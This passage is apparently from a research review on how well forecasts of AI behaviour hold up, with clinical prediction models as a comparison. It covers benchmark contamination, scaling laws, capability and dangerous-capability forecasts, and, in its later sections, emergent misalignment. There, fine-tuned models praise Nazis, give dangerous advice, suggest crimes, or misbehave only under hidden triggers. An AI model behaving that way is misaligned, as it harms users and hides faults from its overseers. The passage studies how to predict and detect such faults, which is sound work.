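Badgeley and colleagues tested how much the network relied on shortcuts by comparing fractures with non-fractures from similar patients. Matching on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls reduced the AUROC to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner, urgency and other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. They did not test the network at a new hospital, but it would probably have failed at one that used its scanners differently.

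Some of these clues, such as age, are good evidence of a fracture, because old people break their hips more often. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, and will count it twice if the network's forecast also depends on it. Shortcuts are not inevitable. Another team's network kept an AUROC of 0.99 after similar matching, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on.

A predictor's discrimination can drop in new data even when the predictor has no fault. Van Calster and colleagues, who argue against calling any predictor "validated", cite a test of 104 predictors of cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. The new data came from clinical trials, whose participants tend to resemble each other, and it is harder to rank people whose risks are similar. After researchers adjusted for this, the median rose to 0.68, so the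 similarity between participants explains about a third of the drop. The rest presumably has other causes, such as overfitting.

Researchers published many predictors during the covid-19 pandemic, most of them poor. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as new studies appeared. The last update covered 606 prognostic predictors, counting both new ones and tests of existing ones. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high for 545, unclear for 32 and low for 29. The most common problem was too small a sample, which affected about two-thirds of them, and more than half had an inadequate evaluation of performance.

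One of the better candidates was the Wang model, which forecasts whether a patient in hospital with covid-19 will die there. It was among eight predictors that *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* selected for external validation, after excluding those with badly chosen patients or poor relevance. Van Calster and colleagues report how it did in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries:

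| Measure | Ideal | Pooled result | Range to expect in a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The AUROC of 0.77 looks respectable on its own, but a hospital adopting this predictor could see from a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many. The predictor overestimated total deaths in some groups and underestimated them in others, which suggests that the groups differed in how ill the patients were or how well doctors treated them. The calibration slope was too low in almost every group, which is the usual sign of overfitting. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* later found a similar slope, 0.55, in low- and middle-income countries.

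### The same faults in AI evaluation

Each of these faults could affect forecasts about AI models, and for several of them there is already good evidence.

| Fault | Clinical example | AI practice exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Antibiotic orders as an input | Testing AI models on questions from their training data |
| Shortcut predictors | Scanner type in hip X-rays | Using multiple-choice tests, or prompts written from a few templates |
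| Altered outcome definition | Three definitions of sepsis | Changing the automated grader |
| Different case mix | Testing heart-disease predictors on trial participants | Applying results from test prompts to real users |
| Small samples | Covid-19 predictors | Fitting forecasts to a few dozen AI models |
| Selective reporting | Publishing one favourable external validation | Publishing the best of many private tests |

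Leakage is best known in AI as benchmark contamination. The text used to train an AI model may include benchmark questions with their answers, so a high score can reflect memory instead of ability. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some AI models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and those more likely to reproduce GSM8K's own questions tended to drop further. The leading AI models of the time showed little sign of the problem. A forecast based on contaminated scores would overrate the AI models that had memorised the most.

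A closer parallel to the antibiotic orders would be a predictor that used the number of extra safety tests a developer had run. Staff run more tests on an AI model that already worries them, so the number might predict trouble quite well without adding anything to what they know. Researchers could check for this as Kamran and colleagues did, by using only information recorded before anyone became suspicious.

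The options in a multiple-choice test can give away the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four AI models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. A detector of harmful prompts could have a similar weakness if the harmful prompts in its training data were mostly long and the harmless ones short. Researchers could reveal this with Badgeley's method, by matching the prompts on length, topic and template and seeing whether the detector still worked.

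Changing the outcome definition can have a far larger effect in AI than it did for sepsis. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's graders disagreed so widely about the same replies that a predictor built on one grader's judgments could look useless when tested against another's.

Case mix can mislead AI developers in two ways. First, test prompts differ from what users type, which may be one reason why OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts predicted changes in real use poorly. Second, a predictor can easily rank AI models that range from tiny to enormous, because size alone separates them. A developer choosing among its own latest AI models has a narrower range to rank, as the researchers did with the trial participants, and should expect a lower AUROC even from a sound predictor.

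Small samples are hard to avoid when each case is an AI model. A forecaster who fits several inputs to a few dozen AI models risks predicting extreme percentages, as the Wang model did, and might not notice if there are only a handful of new AI models to test on.

Selective reporting is hard for outsiders to prove. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's published figures for three of its predictors, including version 1, lay entirely above the pooled results from other researchers, but overfitting or changes over time could also explain this. Van Calster and colleagues worry that journals encourage selective reporting when they demand an external validation, because researchers may report only the one setting where their predictor did well.

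*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents an AI case at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes on pairs of anonymous replies. The site allowed some companies to test many variants privately and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the best score would typically be about two standard errors too high by chance. A developer could prevent this by naming the variant and the test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is.

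## Predicting capabilities from training loss, compute and earlier models

The largest AI training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers try to predict the results beforehand. They train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with computing power (compute), and extend the trend to the model they plan to build. Outside researchers rarely have training records for the leading models, so they mostly extend trends in published test scores.

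### From small training runs to a task score

In pretraining, the first phase of training, an AI model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its errors with the loss, which is higher the less probability the AI model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, give a common formula for the loss:

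L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the AI model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from small training runs. Compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer splits it between N and D to minimise loss, the formula simplifies to L = E + kC^(−γ). Such formulas are called scaling laws.

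The next step is to turn the loss into a score on a particular task, often with an S-shaped curve:

Score = b + a/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and s sets how steeply the score rises.

The last step is to extrapolate. In an invented example, a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The developer makes three small runs, which fit L = 1.8 + 1.2C^(−0.15) and a score curve with L₀ = 2.3 and s = 6:

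| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 26% |
| 10 | 2.65 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 51% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.10 | 83% |

The forecast of 83% is right only if the loss keeps falling at the same rate over another hundredfold increase in compute and the score curve keeps its shape. A developer with only the two smallest runs would have seen scores of 26% and 33%, and could hardly have guessed how steeply scores would rise.

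### Eighteen of 46 tasks

Loss usually follows its formula well, but task scores often do not. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- *Inverse*: scores get worse as the AI models get better at predicting text.
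- *Nonmonotonic*: scores rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.
- *Noisy*: scores improve overall but scatter widely around the trend.
- *Trendless*: scores show no clear relationship with loss.
- *Breakthrough*: scores stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply.

The earlier study claimed good predictions only for averages over many selected tasks, so the two findings are compatible. Averages are easier to forecast because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out. But a developer worried about bioweapons needs a forecast of a model's ability to help build them, and an average over dozens of tasks could hide a jump in that ability.

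Forecasts also depend on the validation text, on which researchers measure the loss. Lourie and his co-authors compared AI models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama reached good scores sooner. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Neither choice of validation text is obviously wrong, so two careful forecasters could disagree about which training data will produce the more capable model.

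Two laboratories can find different scaling trends on the same task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's AI models improved smoothly while the other's scores went up and down. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while the other found a trend across a wider range of losses.

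The 39% comes from one collection of tasks, and better methods might raise it. Lourie and colleagues say they have shown only that scaling laws are unreliable under current practice. Still, the tasks were ordinary, well-known benchmarks, so a forecaster should check that a task scales predictably before relying on its scaling curve.

### Why multiple-choice scores were hard to predict

Researchers call it emergence when an ability is absent in small AI models and appears in larger ones. Some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because the scoring counts only finished tasks, which hides steady improvement in the individual steps. If a task takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time.

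Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of AI models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they took the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer among everything it could have written, divided it by the total probability of all the listed options, and marked the question right if the correct option had the highest share.

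Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is harder to predict because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. For example, a small AI model might give 4% probability to the right answer and 2% to a wrong one, while a larger model might give them 8% and 10%. The larger model gives the right answer twice as much probability but gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer's group studied ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and found that the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they took the other options into account, that share fell to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score changes more gradually than accuracy, but it did not help because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

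This account explains much of the early failure to predict benchmark scores from loss. It applies less directly to newer tests that require an AI model to repair software or break into a computer, because these have no list of wrong answers. Schaeffer's group studied multiple-choice tests because they were popular and comparatively simple, and scores on even those were hard to predict.

### Smoother outcomes and better predictors

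One reply is to forecast something smoother than accuracy. Brandfonbrener's team trained 528 AI models on six very different datasets and predicted the loss on one body of text from the loss on another:

L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

Here L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are their lowest achievable values, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. The researchers also used formulas of this type to predict the loss on the correct answers to test questions. They checked the fits on six larger AI models, each trained with 20 times the compute of the biggest run used for fitting, and the fits predicted their losses well. However, Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that the probability of the right answer is the predictable part, and a developer who knows this probability still does not know whether the AI model will choose that answer.

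*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI models trained on the same data have similar capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ. A developer who keeps the training data fixed can therefore use loss to choose between two designs. But the developer cannot tell from this comparison what the better design will be able to do, and the relationship no longer holds if the data change, as they often do between one AI model and the next.

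In the same experiments, finding a good scaling law took extensive tuning. The researchers fitted laws to AI models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and varied training settings such as how fast the model learns. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but trying 256 produced an accurate one, which also predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who tunes them badly may wrongly conclude that no law exists.

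Extrapolating far beyond the data is risky even after careful tuning. When the researchers estimated the law several times from separate samples, the estimates were similar near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because their values of E differed. In the invented example above, a final loss of 2.2 instead of 2.1 would lower the score from 83% to 73%.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of using a fixed formula. They used 144 training runs, each with results on 66 tasks. For a new run, the predictor takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the AI model assigned to individual tokens, then forecasts the scores for the rest of training. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the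 true future loss.

In a test close to external validation, the predictor was also applied to AI models from another family and to one with a different architecture. The models from the other family had up to 12 billion parameters, while the largest in the predictor's development data had 1 billion. The predictor again had the lowest error of all the methods. The error of the S-shaped curves was about four times as high as on new runs of familiar AI models. In a separate test on 13 tasks left out of its training, the predictor's error did not rise. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, which is good calibration.

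About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that took the task scores so far as input, and 10% came from the detailed token probabilities. An AI model's earlier scores therefore seem to be the best predictor of its later ones. They help a developer decide whether to continue a training run, but not whether to start one. The gains were uneven. On BoolQ, the average error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always predicting the task's average score. All 66 tasks had fixed answers, so nobody knows yet how well the method would forecast an AI model's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

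### Forecasting from a general capability scale

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Forecasters can therefore rate each model on a single scale of general capability, predict how ratings will rise, and use the predicted ratings to predict scores on a given task. One such scale is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Another is Elo, a chess rating system that Chatbot Arena uses to rate models from its users' votes.

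Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score at a given time. Two predicted a score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted the general scale, z, from one of these inputs, x, with a straight line, and then the score, y, with an S-shaped curve:

z = cx + d

y = 1/(1 + e^(−(ez + f)))

In the second formula, the e multiplying z is a fitted constant. They fitted the curve to all the AI models, but the straight line only to those at the frontier. A model was at the frontier if no earlier model had done better or, when compute was the input, if no model with less compute had done better.

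To test the methods, they sorted 38 AI models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

| General scale used | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
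| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicted well because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But the test included only frontier models, and some forecast periods were as short as two months. The results are too limited to prove that 8.2 is really better than 9.5, or that either method works a year ahead.

### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

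In February 2025, Pimpale's team used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three harder benchmarks for January 2026. SWE-Bench Verified tests AI models on fixing real software bugs, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench uses open-ended machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how hard people try to get the best out of an AI model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified with the researchers' own simple tools, while the best public system built on it fixed 62%. The low-elicitation forecasts were 54% for SWE-Bench Verified and 55% for Cybench. A fair test of these forecasts would need newer AI models run with the same simple tools, so the best published scores can test only the high-elicitation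 forecasts. For RE-Bench, the researchers had data only for low elicitation.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results, along with the median forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
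| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecasts all had smaller errors than the simplest baseline, which assumes that the best score will not change. Their error was 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 9 for the baseline, and 16 points on Cybench, compared with 47. The survey was about as accurate as the trend forecasts on those two benchmarks and much more accurate on RE-Bench, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.

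Pimpale's team had warned that the forecasts might be too low because they ignored the growing use of inference compute, the computing power an AI model uses while it works on an answer. The forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, which fits this warning, although weak elicitation may also explain part of the RE-Bench error. The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. The warning was sensible, but no one could have used it to work out which forecasts to raise.

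The forecast dates had mixed success too. The team expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This forecast was close, as Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The team also expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, but they did so about a year earlier. That date was inside the forecast interval, which was almost eight years wide.

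Other forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

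### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

The survey also asked about OpenAI's official risk levels, which are closer measures of real danger than benchmark scores. All three levels it asked about rose. The median forecaster had given a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity level from low to medium during 2025, a 65% chance of the same change for autonomy (the ability to act without human control), and a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

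These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related cases are far too few to judge the forecasters, but their biggest mistake was on the weapons question, where an error could matter most. Many respondents did not expect AI models to meaningfully help non-experts. In Hong's laboratory trial, by contrast, experts and experienced forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did.

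The two results may be compatible, because a company's risk level is partly a judgement about which precautions to take, while the trial counted completed laboratory tasks. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so a fourth forecast could not be scored. Forecasts would leave a more usable record if they predicted outcomes that the developer cannot redefine.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a more stable outcome. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. The tasks come mostly from software and research engineering.

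On 7 April 2026, before METR had published a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026) forecast it in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. He then fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon for 14 recent AI models. For Mythos Preview, the line predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours.

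On 8 May, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so Donahue's forecast of 2.7 hours was about 13% too low. It was still much closer than the previous best of 1.5 hours, which a forecast of no change would have given. But Donahue also tried other curves and other sets of AI models, which gave forecasts from 0.9 to 4.3 hours, and he warned that 2.7 hours was only a rough guide. One accurate forecast is not enough to show that his preferred line will predict the next result.

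The 50% forecast is harder to score because METR has few tasks long enough to test it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even its updated set has relatively few tasks that the latest AI models fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. The 80% figures are also uncertain, by more than Donahue's error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that they should perhaps be about 20% higher, and that an increase of anywhere from 0 to 50% is hard to rule out.

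A panel of experts made a worse forecast over a longer period. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest 80% horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 3.4 hours, and a group of people with strong forecasting records answered 3.5. Mythos Preview had nearly reached both figures before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

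The experts' answer is almost exactly what METR's original trend estimate, a doubling every seven months, would give starting from 1.5 hours. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would give about 7.5 hours, though this comparison is rough because the tenfold figure is for the 50% horizon. The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have been less surprised in May.

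Individual forecasters made similar mistakes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, the forecaster considered 24 hours too low. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher likewise reports that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex exceeded expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded the raised expectations.

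### What sudden gains do to a forecast

The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 80.9% in November 2025. Anthropic's next flagship scored 80.8% in February 2026, and the best score rose to 93.9% in April. A forecast that extended the line from November to February would have predicted no progress and been about 13 points too low for April. The forecast from the year before was too high for January but almost exactly right about when scores would pass 90%. Jumps and pauses can average out over a year or more, so a long trend may predict the general pace of progress well even when it predicts the next model's score badly.

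Unfortunately, the next AI model is the one a developer has to decide about. If a company had planned extra security for AI models that scored 80% on Cybench, a forecast of 66% for January 2026 would have suggested it had time to prepare. But AI models passed 80% before the end of 2025. To be ready in time, the company would have needed to add a margin of at least 14 points to the forecast, and it could have known to add that much only from a record of earlier forecasting errors.

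Sudden gains are also harder to measure. Mythos Preview scored higher than any AI model in Donahue's data on all six benchmarks he could use to check his forecast, so each of those predictions extrapolated beyond his data. On Anthropic's capability index, the model was above the earlier trend, but the error bars were large because few benchmarks are hard enough for such a capable AI model. Forecasters are most likely to lack the difficult tests they need when an AI model improves unexpectedly.

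The hardest case to predict is a breakthrough task on which every earlier AI model scored zero. Researchers cannot tell from those scores alone whether the next model will also score zero or suddenly succeed. They can sometimes see progress by scoring the separate steps, as in the ten-step example, but some abilities still appear abruptly even with finer measures. For these, testing a model repeatedly during training is safer than relying on a forecast made before training began, because each test reduces how far researchers have to extrapolate.

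## Predicting misbehaviour from training data and internal signals

Trends in past scores are little help in predicting how a new training dataset will change an AI model's behaviour. Researchers have tried to predict this from the dataset itself and from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault makes an AI model misbehave broadly.

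Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code does. After the car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurdly wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when checking training data by eye. Their explanation is that an AI model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Imitating a malicious character makes bad advice easier to produce, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviours.

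Training on bad data does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of 12 open AI models, found it consistently in only two. It was usually worse in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size), and stopping the training early avoided it in most cases. A developer therefore needs a forecast for the particular AI model and dataset.

### AlignmentForecastBench

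Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench in September 2026 to test such forecasts. It contains the cases described earlier, which combine 17 AI models, 32 datasets and 16 bad behaviours. Ten of the datasets contain a deliberate fault, such as invented medical statistics. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from real chat data, and most of these have bad examples mixed in.

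The researchers had each AI model answer every multiple-choice question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. They set the allowance for harmless drift, which a significant rise had to exceed to count as an event, at

μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets caused in the same AI model. The researchers set K for each AI model so that harmless data would cross the line at most 5% of the time. The labels are fairly reliable, since sampling the answers again would change about 2% of them. One of the six harmless datasets was also in the test set, which is a small leak, but removing it from the threshold changed only eight labels and hardly affected the results.

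The researchers built their predictor on the 12 weaker AI models and tested it on the five most capable, using only datasets it had not seen. This is much closer to a developer's situation than a random split. However, all of the five except DeepSeek-V3.1 had a relative among the 12. For example, the 12 included the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, which was in the test set.

The predictor has four inputs, all available before fine-tuning:

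- x₁, how often the behaviour rose in the development cases
- x₂, how coherently the dataset pushes an AI model towards that behaviour
- x₃, the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 behaviours, which indicates how broadly it will corrupt
- x₄, how often the AI model already picks the misaligned answer

For x₂ and x₃, one AI model reads 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and a second AI model turns the report into scores. A logistic regression then combines the inputs, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

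ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96x₁ − 0.50x₂ + 2.40x₃ − 0.19x₄

A case that is average on every measurement gets a predicted probability of 12%. If x₂ and x₃ are both one standard deviation higher, the probability is 48%. x₂ has an unexpected negative weight, but it is almost the same measurement as x₃ (their correlation is 0.97), and the predictor works just as well without x₂.

More flexible machine-learning methods did worse than logistic regression on the five stronger AI models, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77, against 0.79. On new datasets with familiar, weaker AI models, they had reached up to 0.95, against 0.92 for logistic regression. The researchers had avoided choosing one of the more flexible methods by judging each method on how well it forecast AI models left out of the development set.

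### Good ranking, bad percentages

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with four inputs | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression without reading the dataset (x₁ and x₄) | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Past frequency of the behaviour alone (x₁) | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Open AI model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 | 0.165 |
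| Constant forecast of 22% | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| 17 frontier AI models, prompted without the four inputs | 0.48 to 0.65 | – |
| Each AI model forecasting its own change | 0.448 | – |
| The AI model's own earlier behaviour alone (x₄) | 0.410 | – |

The baseline is a constant forecast of about 22%, the share of test cases with an event (95 of 426). Its Brier score is 0.223 × 0.777, or about 0.173. The logistic regression improves on this by 23%, which is useful but modest. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression from the same inputs, but its percentages were less accurate than the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

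Some of this may be due to the test design, because GPT-5.6 Sol was given a description of what counted as an event but not the numerical threshold, whereas the regression was trained on cases labelled with that threshold. Recalibration might also correct much of the error, since GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well. The regression did not need recalibration. Its calibration error was 0.05, meaning that its forecasts were typically about five percentage points away from the observed frequencies. Frontier AI models prompted without the inputs had errors of 0.11 to 0.12.

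Forecasts based only on how often each behaviour had occurred in the past ranked cases better than any of the prompted frontier AI models. But for a given behaviour, these forecasts are the same for every dataset, so they cannot help a developer choose between datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases about the same behaviour, their AUROC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance, while the full predictor, which reads the data, reached 0.79.

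The predictor does not help identify which AI models are vulnerable. Three of its four inputs are the same for every AI model, and the fourth, x₄, did worse than guessing when used alone. x₄'s poor result seems to contradict Hu's finding that earlier scores are the best guide to later ones. The results probably differ because the outcome here is a rise from the starting rate, and an AI model that starts high tends to show a smaller rise. Earlier behaviour might be much more useful for forecasting the final rate.

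Another approach is to fine-tune weaker AI models on the same dataset and observe the results. When three frontier AI models were shown these results, their AUROCs rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. This is still below the regression's AUROC, and the extra training runs cost money.

### How far the benchmark result goes

The AUROC of 0.801 has a reported standard error of about 0.03, which is too small because it was calculated as if the 426 cases were independent. When the researchers redrew the split 200 times, holding out different AI models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, which is a better guide to the uncertainty.

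A bigger worry is that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour. Deleting suspect examples from a real dataset had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. In conversations of up to 30 turns, scored on a scale where 10 is the most concerning, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 averaged 2.91 with the deletion and 2.95 without it. There was no sign of a benefit in ten-turn conversations. Even on the multiple-choice questions, deleting 244 of the 1,000 examples at random worked better for GPT-4.1 than deleting those the forecasts flagged, although the reverse was true for two other models.

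The labels could also miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts, so a forecast of "no rise" could be correct for the test questions but badly wrong for some users. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. That rose to 25% when the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. It misbehaved when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip, but not when the user mentioned a road trip.

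A single misalignment rate also doesn't show how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight AI models and 13 datasets, shows that fine-tuned models with the same rate on the usual eight questions can misbehave in different ways. AlignmentForecastBench distinguishes kinds of misbehaviour better because it labels each of its 16 behaviours separately.

Finally, the benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which an AI model learns to imitate example answers, and only datasets of 1,000 examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. OpenAI's experiments produced emergent misalignment this way too, by rewarding wrong answers, but the predictor has not been tested on reinforcement learning.

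### Persona features

As an AI model reads text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents these activations using a few features from a very large set, and people can often recognise what a feature stands for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data.

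They then turned the features up and down. The one with the strongest effect on misbehaviour is usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained versions. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature can affect the behaviour.

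The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the others, but the researchers had used nine of the misaligned versions to find the feature, so the perfect score comes partly from development data. Every version also came from the same model. Another model would need its own autoencoder and its own search for a suitable feature, and the researchers did not test whether a fixed threshold would carry over.

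In datasets that mixed good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour showed up in the tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This is suggestive evidence of an early warning, but the warning comes at a smaller share of bad data rather than at an earlier time. Nobody followed the models trained on 5% bad examples to see whether they misbehaved later, or measured how often the feature rises when nothing is wrong.

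The feature may have been picking up misbehaviour that the tests missed. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix with 5% insecure code did misbehave when asked for Python strings. Their mixtures differed from OpenAI's, so testing this explanation would require measuring the feature and the hidden misbehaviour in the same models.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. An unknown fault that develops over a long training run would be much harder to find.

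### Probes that predict a response

A probe is a small classifier that takes an AI model's activations as input. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations at the last token of a prompt, before the AI model had written anything. For each prompt, the probes predicted whether the response would refuse a request, decline to answer an unanswerable question, or break a required format, among other things.

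To limit errors, the researchers used a method based on conformal prediction. They took a held-out set of prompts and found the lowest confidence level, q, at which the probe was right at least 90% of the time:

(correct forecasts with confidence of at least q) / (all forecasts with confidence of at least q) ≥ 0.9

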